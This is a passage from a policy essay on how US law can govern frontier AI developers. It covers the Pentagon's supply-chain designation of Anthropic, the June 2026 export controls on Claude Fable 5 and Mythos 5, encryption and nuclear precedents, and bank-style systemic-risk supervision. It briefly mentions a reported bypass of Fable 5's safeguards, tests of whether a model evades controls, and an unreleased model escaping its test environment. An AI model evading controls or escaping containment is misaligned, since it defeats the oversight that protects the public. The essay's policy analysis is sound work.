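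Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone and did not reach the constitutional questions. She objected that, under the majority's definition, a person "manipulates" a doorknob by turning it. She argued that because the word ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, it should have a similar meaning. Congress had acted after warnings from intelligence agencies, and in her view it wanted to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means (Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026)).

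Henderson's reading fits the list better, although the majority can point out that the list also includes "extract data", which need not involve malice. The phrase "any person" does not settle the question, because it covers who can pose a risk but not what that person must do.

Her reading would also avoid a problem for AI safety. On the majority's reading, training a model to refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon might count as manipulating the product to "deny" its use. An agency would still have to find that the risk was significant and exclusion necessary, but a developer could no longer defend itself by arguing that it had acted openly and for safety reasons.

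CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that other contractors' ordinary licence terms could now put them in Anthropic's position. That may overstate the immediate danger, since the Pentagon has little reason to exclude suppliers it depends on over minor terms, but a company negotiating with the Pentagon would still know that it could lose more than the contract by refusing.

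### Where the dispute stands

Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute while the case continued. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

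That month, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that in practice, under the early orders, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Lin's August ruling went against the wider bans, and the September ruling left the Pentagon's exclusion in force.

The boundary is less clear when a contractor uses Claude as a tool. The Justice Department told the California court that designation under the older statute would not stop a contractor with a general licence for Claude from using it to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon could still forbid such use in a particular contract.

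On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

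### The case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a technology executive who decides which military operations are acceptable. This argument applies whether or not Anthropic is trustworthy. If several suppliers each imposed their own rules, an officer planning an operation would have to check every company's policy as well as the law.

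Officials also said Anthropic had wanted a say in live military decisions. Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

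Katsas acknowledged that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation and that an unrestricted one might generate a false target. He held that the president and the defence secretary must balance those risks. That is a strong argument against letting a court or a company choose the Pentagon's weapons, and Amodei himself accepted that the military makes military decisions.

It is a weaker argument for forcing a supplier to take part. A company that declines to sell a product for a certain use cannot veto that use if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors without such objections, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. The argument would be stronger if only one developer had a capability the military urgently needed, because that developer's refusal would then determine what the military could do.

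The "all lawful uses" standard also depends heavily on the law being up to date. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI could legally do things Congress had never considered, such as combining scattered records into a detailed picture of millions of people. Congress could settle that by changing the surveillance laws, which would bind every supplier. Until it does, restrictions in a developer's contract are a poor substitute, because the Pentagon can replace the developer.

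### What the buyer does not check

Purchasing lets officials examine frontier models more closely before anyone uses them than most other legal categories do. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before they install it, using prompts that resemble real military tasks. If a version fails, they can reject it without a new statute or a finding that anyone has broken the law.

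The Pentagon tests whether a model suits its own needs. It has good reason to care about foreign spies, reliability and secrecy, but much less reason to examine how the public version talks to a lonely teenager or helps an anonymous user with a virus. A contract for Claude Gov does not give the Pentagon authority over every model that Anthropic trains for its own research. A developer that sells nothing to the government has none of a contractor's duties, however capable its models are.

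The buyer's interests can conflict with the public's. Regulators usually ask a company for more safeguards than it wants to provide, but in this dispute the company wanted a safeguard against the surveillance of Americans and the government wanted it removed. An agency that is both customer and supervisor may judge a restriction by how much it interferes with the agency's own work. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and would normally have no right to enforce its terms.

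The contract also gives the government little leverage over a successful developer. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, just over 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The risk label was a much greater financial threat. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because other companies would drop Claude to protect their own government business. The government's power therefore came mainly from its influence over thousands of other contractors, and Lin found that it had exceeded the law in using that influence.

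Congress could use that influence more predictably by writing safety conditions for everything the government buys. In 1993 President Clinton directed federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star efficiency standard, which gave manufacturers a reason to meet it in the computers they sold to everyone. A similar rule could require any developer selling to the government to secure its model weights and let independent testers examine its most capable systems, including unreleased ones. Developers could still avoid the rule by giving up federal sales, and those with the most to hide might be the most willing to do so.

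## Controlled technology: export licences and the nuclear and encryption precedents

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic because it was a customer, and because other companies wanted to sell to it. Export controls apply to an item, such as a machine tool, a chip or a program, and bind whoever holds it, even if they have never sold to the government. They can also stop a sale at once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

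### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Most goods can leave the United States without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

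The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so even an email can be an export. The definition also covers releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a US work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

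BIS usually publishes its controls as general rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department keeps the letters private and often issues a public rule later. Such a letter is a kind of designation, although it singles out a company's product rather than the company.

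These decisions are hard to challenge because the export control statute exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the official text on GovInfo. That Act normally requires agencies to consult the public before issuing a rule and lets people sue over arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

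### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software. Soon afterwards, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

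At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

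In principle, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. People open an account with little more than an email address, and they can disguise their location with a virtual private network, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Knowing their location would not have been enough, since a German student in Chicago counted as foreign. Business customers had the same problem with their own staff, because a company's internal software might send an employee's request to Fable 5 without anyone choosing the model. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

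On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the release of Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees work with it again. Fable 5 remained blocked, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which fits export control's main concern with who receives an item. Officials could vet a short list of organisations more easily than the general public.

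The letter also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would initially release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic took on something close to advance duties, though no statute sets them out and no other developer has to follow them.

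### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses such risks.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials gave no details when they first asked the company to take down Fable 5.

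The two sides also disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said it had tested other public models, including a Chinese one, and that they could do everything the report had shown Fable 5 doing. If so, the letter blocked one source of an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. The government's case for speed is still good in principle, because a rule that takes six months to write will arrive too late when officials believe that a model's safeguards have failed and that attackers could benefit.

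### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, and neither fits well. One was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will support military intelligence in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Iran. But the letter covered every foreigner, including people with no connection to military intelligence in those countries.

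The other ground was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Congress tied this power to an interagency process for identifying the technology. Kessler said that no interagency review took place before the letter and that none was required.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes this argument most fully. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the model's weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill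 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best reply is that a foreign developer could acquire some of Fable 5's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

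Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a particular answer from a model could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would tie the control much more closely to the danger, but it would not support a ban on every use of a model unless officials could show that the safeguards were too weak to stop such answers.

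Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and there are no reports that a court ruled on the legal questions.

The letter may influence developers anyway. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which they give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers who stay out of it now know that the bureau can restrict their models. Having seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days, developers may feel some pressure to join.

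### Encryption: from munition to ordinary software

On the night of the shutdown, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as if it were a weapon. He also noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, including encryption in the 1990s, had mostly failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption exports under the same list that covered tanks and missiles. American companies could usually sell only weakened versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

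Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key would have taken Goldberg's computers 65,536 times as long:

3.5 hours × 2^16 ≈ 229,000 hours, or about 26 years

The government began to allow exports of 56-bit products around that time, with conditions. In July 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A compute threshold for AI models can go out of date in a similar way.

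Another Berkeley student, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. When he asked the State Department in 1992, it told him he would need a licence, as an arms dealer would. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain their ideas to one another.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list. He wrote in his order that the government was controlling the software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it contained. Bernstein continued his lawsuit against the new rules, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one because the rules allowed officials to block publication without clear standards, a firm deadline or prompt review by a judge.

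The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most countries, usually after a single government review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The *Bernstein* decision, though famous, therefore does not bind any court. In a similar case in 2000, *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

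An odd distinction from the old dispute over encryption survives in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which exempts a printed book of encryption source code from export rules but may not exempt the same code on a disk.

These cases offer less help to someone who wants to publish a model's weights, because a programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible, because the protections that the Ninth Circuit found missing would have been just as useful to Anthropic in June.

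### Nuclear power: from state monopoly to licensed industry

Congress went much further with nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly every plant that could produce that material. Information about weapons and reactors was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

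In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run nuclear reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. The licences required companies to follow safety rules and accept inspections. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

Few companies wanted to run nuclear reactors, because private insurers would cover only $60 million for each reactor and a bad accident could cost far more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability per accident at the combined total of $560 million. Operators now pay for most of the protection themselves. Each buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute to a pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

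A liability cap like this would weaken AI developers' incentive to be careful, and that incentive is already too small for the largest disasters. A shared pool has a better effect, since each developer might have to pay for a competitor's accident and so would have reason to care how safe its competitors are. Frontier developers entered the business without needing a cap.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it favoured promotion, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between different agencies. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict today because it both promotes and restricts American exports.

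### Why one control lasted

Encryption controls eroded because anyone could copy a program at almost no cost and foreign programmers could write their own. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption, so powerful businesses opposed the controls. By contrast, a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. Few businesses need either material, and most governments have agreed to international inspections.

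Nuclear secrets were much harder to protect than nuclear materials. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, though that information did not give anyone the plutonium to build a bomb.

| | Encryption software | Nuclear weapons material | Frontier models |
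|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | A skilled programmer | Large, specialised plants | Huge numbers of advanced chips |
| Making a copy | Almost free | As hard as making the first | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |
| Ordinary demand | Nearly everyone online | A few industries and laboratories | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Taking it back | Impossible once public | Possible, since inspectors can count it | Possible only while the developer keeps the weights |

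A frontier model is therefore most like nuclear material during training, and most like encryption once its weights are public. This is a reason to control the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in November 2026 with a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are going to a foreign data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

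The November rule also covers remote access but is far easier to comply with than the June letter. It requires a data centre to find out where its largest customers have their headquarters, whereas the letter would have required Anthropic to establish the nationality of every user. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but which the government never enforced.

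Chips are still a weaker control point than uranium. Factories make them by the million for ordinary businesses, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that trains a harmless one. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of AI ability with less computing power, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much since the 1940s.

### Foreigners and dangerous users

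No other category in American law has stopped a frontier model as quickly as export control did. The Commerce Department did not have to identify an injured victim or get a judge's approval. Florida, by contrast, sued OpenAI eleven days before Lutnick's letter and in early December was still waiting for a ruling on its request for an injunction.

The speed came partly from secrecy. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. A private letter also gives other developers no standard to meet. They could see that Anthropic had lost two models, but not how serious a safeguard failure would have to be for them to lose one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able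 to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute. Others have proposed a standing regulator.

Export law also restricts access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, a criminal in Ohio could lawfully have used it under the June letter, but a security engineer at a British hospital could not. As R Street notes, nothing in the letter stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. Rozenshtein points out that the rule on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem, so it may even have delayed the fix.

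The deemed export rule can apply to a company's internal work before it releases anything, while platform and consumer law mostly do not. Giving a foreign researcher access to a model's weights could require a licence even if no customer ever sees the model. But the licence would only determine who may work on the model. It would not require anyone to test it, and a team made up entirely of Americans could train and run the same model without BIS's permission.

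Export control is least useful for open-weight models. Part 734 generally exempts software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on sharing. BIS could write an exception for model weights, as it has for computer files that let a machine make a gun, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. This might deter an American developer from publishing weights, but it would do little about copies people had already downloaded or models that foreign developers train and publish.

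## Systemically important institutions: supervision of firms whose failure spreads

Export controls can take a model away from its users within hours, but they do not require anyone to examine it. Bank supervisors watch the largest banks year-round and see records that customers and investors never do, though they seldom ban a product. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the strictest form of this supervision for firms whose collapse could bring down others. This strictest form does not cover frontier developers today because US law reserves it for financial companies.

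### How one failure became many

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, its failure hurt people who had never dealt with it. The Reserve Primary Fund, which savers treated as almost as safe as a bank account, had lent Lehman $785 million. A day later the fund's shares were worth 97 cents on the dollar, and investors began pulling their money out of similar funds. Those funds also lent to ordinary companies, which then found it hard to borrow for wages and supplies.

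The insurer AIG was connected to other firms in a different way, through its promises to cover banks' losses on mortgage investments. When the banks demanded collateral, AIG could not provide it. The government had let Lehman fail, but it rescued AIG. The Congressional Research Service's *"Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2024) suggests that "too interconnected to fail" describes such firms more accurately, since size is only one reason a failure spreads.

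The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put the Federal Reserve in charge of stricter rules for large banking groups. They must:

- hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything;
- undergo stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates their losses in an imaginary severe recession;
- write a "living will", a plan for selling or closing the business in an orderly way if it fails;
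- admit examiners, who follow one bank continuously and do much of their work on its premises.

Capital is the most important of these. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion of loans, using $92 billion from depositors and lenders and $8 billion from shareholders. If $5 billion of the loans go bad, the shareholders lose most of their money, but the bank can still repay everyone else. If $10 billion go bad, the bank has $90 billion left and owes $92 billion.

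Congress at first applied the stricter rules to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve can still apply some rules to groups with more than $100 billion. By September 2024 only one bank under these rules had failed, Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and it was in the tier with the lightest requirements. The government then guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the deposit insurance limit.

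### A score for global banks

An international formula helps to decide how much extra capital the world's largest banks need. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories: size, cross-border business, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. For each category, the formula takes the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies it by 10,000 to express it in basis points. The final score is the average of the five results.

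An invented bank might have these shares:

| Category | Share | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4% | 400 |
| Cross-border business | 2% | 200 |
| Connections with other financial firms | 3% | 300 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 1% | 100 |
| Complexity | 2% | 200 |

(400 + 200 + 300 + 100 + 200) ÷ 5 = 240 basis points

A score of 130 or more normally makes a bank systemically important. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Systemically important bank buffers* puts scores from 230 to 329 in the second band, which requires extra capital of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe government bond. If the invented bank had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need an extra $15 billion of capital.

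The bank could save money by becoming slightly less systemically important. Cutting its share of size from 4% to 3.4% would lower its score to 228, which is in the first band, where the extra requirement is 1%, or $10 billion. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that publishes the results, listed 29 banks in November 2025. They were the same banks as the year before, but some had changed bands.

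The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately ignores how likely the failure is. That would appeal to anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but cannot estimate its probability. The formula is harder to apply to AI developers. It scores each bank by its share of the sample's total, and a share of a few per cent is meaningful because the sample includes at least 75 banks. There are so few AI developers that one of them would always get a high score, even if hardly anyone depended on AI. Menlo Ventures, for example, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of API revenue, which would count as 4,000 basis points in a category that measured it.

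### The entry test for other companies

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act allows the Financial Stability Oversight Council to place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and most of its other nine voting members head financial regulators. A designation needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Secretary's. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) notes that this gives the Secretary a veto.

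To designate a company, the Council must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The statute lists eleven factors, such as how much the company has borrowed, how much of that it must repay soon and how closely it is tied to large banks. The company can argue its case at a hearing, and it has 30 days to sue if it loses. The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

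The last of the eleven factors is any other risk-related matter the Council considers appropriate, but the Council can apply it to an AI developer only if the company is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities. This means that financial activities account for at least 85% of its revenue or its assets. The Federal Reserve adopted a rule defining the phrase in 2013 (Insurance Journal, 2013).

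A developer with $60 billion in revenue would need to earn $51 billion of it from finance to meet the revenue test. Some data processing for banks counts as a financial activity, but developers also sell to software companies, hospitals and the public. Frontier developers therefore appear to fall outside section 113, however much damage their collapse might do to the financial system.

### Four designations, none of which lasted

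The Council has used section 113 on four companies.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it sold $272 billion of assets |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, although its total assets had grown |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

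GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. Besides selling assets, it cut its short-term borrowing by 86% and reorganised its business, so it was much less dangerous when it left the list than when it joined. Prudential's release is harder to explain, because much of the Council's published reasoning was redacted or supported keeping the company on the list.

The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation as arbitrary and capricious. She accepted that MetLife could count as predominantly financial, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016), but found that the Council had broken its own published standards. Its guidance called for assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress.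 The Council instead assumed that MetLife was already in distress and considered what would follow, without properly estimating the losses to other firms.

Collyer also faulted the Council for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife. The Council argued that this cost was irrelevant to whether the company threatened financial stability. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had ignored cost when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate". According to Dechert's *MetLife opinion turns the tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that the Council could not know whether designation would do more harm than good without considering both. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

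An agency that designated AI developers could face the same objections. Estimating the likelihood of a disaster would be much harder for it than for the Council, because insurers have failed before, whereas no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. A new statute could avoid some of these objections by stating that the agency may act on the size of the possible harm alone, as under the Basel formula, and by specifying which costs it must weigh.

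Winning in court might not have been enough. The Federal Reserve proposed stricter rules for designated nonbank companies but never finished them, partly because it struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers. For years, the four designated companies had the legal status without most of the duties meant to come with it. The Congressional Research Service adds that four companies were too few, since each could complain that its competitors had escaped designation.

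The Council has had more success with what the law calls financial market utilities, which process payments and settle trades. It designated eight in 2012, and all eight were still designated in late 2025. Each kept its existing regulator, and the extra rules mostly covered operational and financial risks the companies already managed. They also got access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. AI developers, which have no established safety regulator, would be more like the insurers.

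### Activities before firms

On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make designation harder. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains that the Council would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating an individual company only if that failed.

The Council would then have to assess how likely the company was to enter financial distress and find that the benefits of designation justified the costs. It would also identify steps the company or its regulators could take to reduce the danger, and expect them to address it within 180 days. The proposal largely restores guidance from 2019, which the Biden administration replaced in 2023.

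Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, told the meeting that it was right to "set the bar for designation very high", according to CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation*. Three advocacy groups objected in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the change would make it harder to designate companies that endanger financial stability. Experience supports their objection, since regulators adopted almost no rules for risky activities after the 2019 guidance gave those rules priority.

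The Council was still working on a final version in mid-July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. An account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes only on the budget and the previous meeting's minutes.

If the danger comes from banks letting AI agents trade without supervision, regulating that activity would cover every model the banks use, including open-weight ones. It would not help with a danger that begins inside the developer, such as an unreleased model breaking out of its test environment, because no financial firm is involved.

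### Failing companies and dangerous models

The comparison between developers and banks combines two claims. One is that a developer's bankruptcy or long outage would damage many other firms. The other is that its models could cause widespread harm, for example by helping someone release a pathogen. The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" for harm from very capable models, whereas bank supervisors use it for trouble that spreads through the financial system.

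A developer's bankruptcy could spread to other firms through its contracts, such as Anthropic's very large commitments to buy computing power. If a data centre company borrows heavily to build for a developer that then stops paying, the company may default too, leaving its lenders with losses and a building equipped with ageing chips.

How far the losses spread would depend on how much of the money was borrowed. The fall in technology shares after 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars but did not cause a banking crisis, largely because shareholders bore the losses. In 2008, many of the losses fell on firms that had borrowed heavily. The Council has at least begun to look at this. In March 2026, Treasury staff briefed it on rising AI investment and on private credit (lending by investment funds rather than banks), according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Bank regulators can already limit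 how much a bank lends to any one borrower, so they can reduce part of this danger without supervising the developer.

During an outage, a bank that relied on one model to screen payments for fraud might have to delay them or let more fraud through. Even without an outage, if ten banks used the same model to decide when to sell bonds, one flaw in it could make them all sell at once. Either could happen while the developer was financially sound.

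The second claim has even less to do with the developer's finances. A company could have plenty of cash, no debt and excellent backup systems, and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon. Bankruptcy might reduce the risk if it stopped the company from training its next model, although any open weights it had published would remain available.

### What would take the place of capital

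The bank duties therefore need different substitutes for each claim.

| Duty | If the developer failed or its service stopped | If its model could cause widespread harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Cash reserves and spare computing power | No close equivalent |
| Stress test | Half the revenue disappears, or a main data centre goes offline | Experts try to get dangerous help from the model or see whether it evades controls |
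| Failure plan | Customers move to another supplier | The company shuts down the model and secures its weights |
| Examination | Debts, contracts and backup systems | Unreleased models, internal use and past incidents |

Capital requirements are the hardest part of bank supervision to adapt to AI developers. Banks must hold a minimum amount of capital because they operate mainly with borrowed money. A developer that has raised most of its money from shareholders could already have far more capital, relative to its size, than any bank. A cash reserve could still help it keep serving customers while it looked for new investors. But the reserve would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe that cost many times what the company was worth, and it could not undo deaths in a pandemic.

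Stress tests are easier to adapt, though the Federal Reserve's latest changes would suit AI badly. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to invite comments every year on its scenarios and models and to average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Outside comments can expose mistakes in a bank test, but if a supervisor published its questions for an AI model, they could end up in the training data, and the model might pass without being safe. Averaging over two years would also mix results from models customers still use with results from models they have stopped using.

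A failure plan would be useful even if a developer went bankrupt for ordinary commercial reasons. The weights of its best model might be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. That buyer might have poor security or plan to remove the model's safeguards. The plan could restrict who may buy the weights and set aside money to pay the security staff until the sale.

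The plan would have to cover both the company running out of money, when customers would want the model to keep running, and the model turning out to be dangerous, when someone would have to switch it off quickly. Anthropic's customers experienced a mild version of a shutdown in June, when they lost Fable 5 for 18 days but could fall back on older models. A supervisor could require a developer and its most important customers to practise the plan.

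Continuous examination carries over best to AI developers, because it does not depend on a sale, a lawsuit or a product launch. Examiners could look at a model that only the developer's own researchers use. They could also follow a problem over months instead of relying on a single test before release.

Examiners' findings depend on what their agency tells them to look for. In August 2026 two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, directed their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners who applied that instruction to an AI developer would study its debts closely but might never ask whether its models could help someone misuse a virus. Supervisors also failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, even though banks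 are much more familiar to them than AI developers.

The Carnegie Endowment draws on how bank supervisors examine a whole company, while *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* draws on how financial regulators monitor the whole system. Another approach would copy a private body that supervises stockbrokers, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns about letting the industry fund such a body. Before 2008, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust when the financial crisis came.

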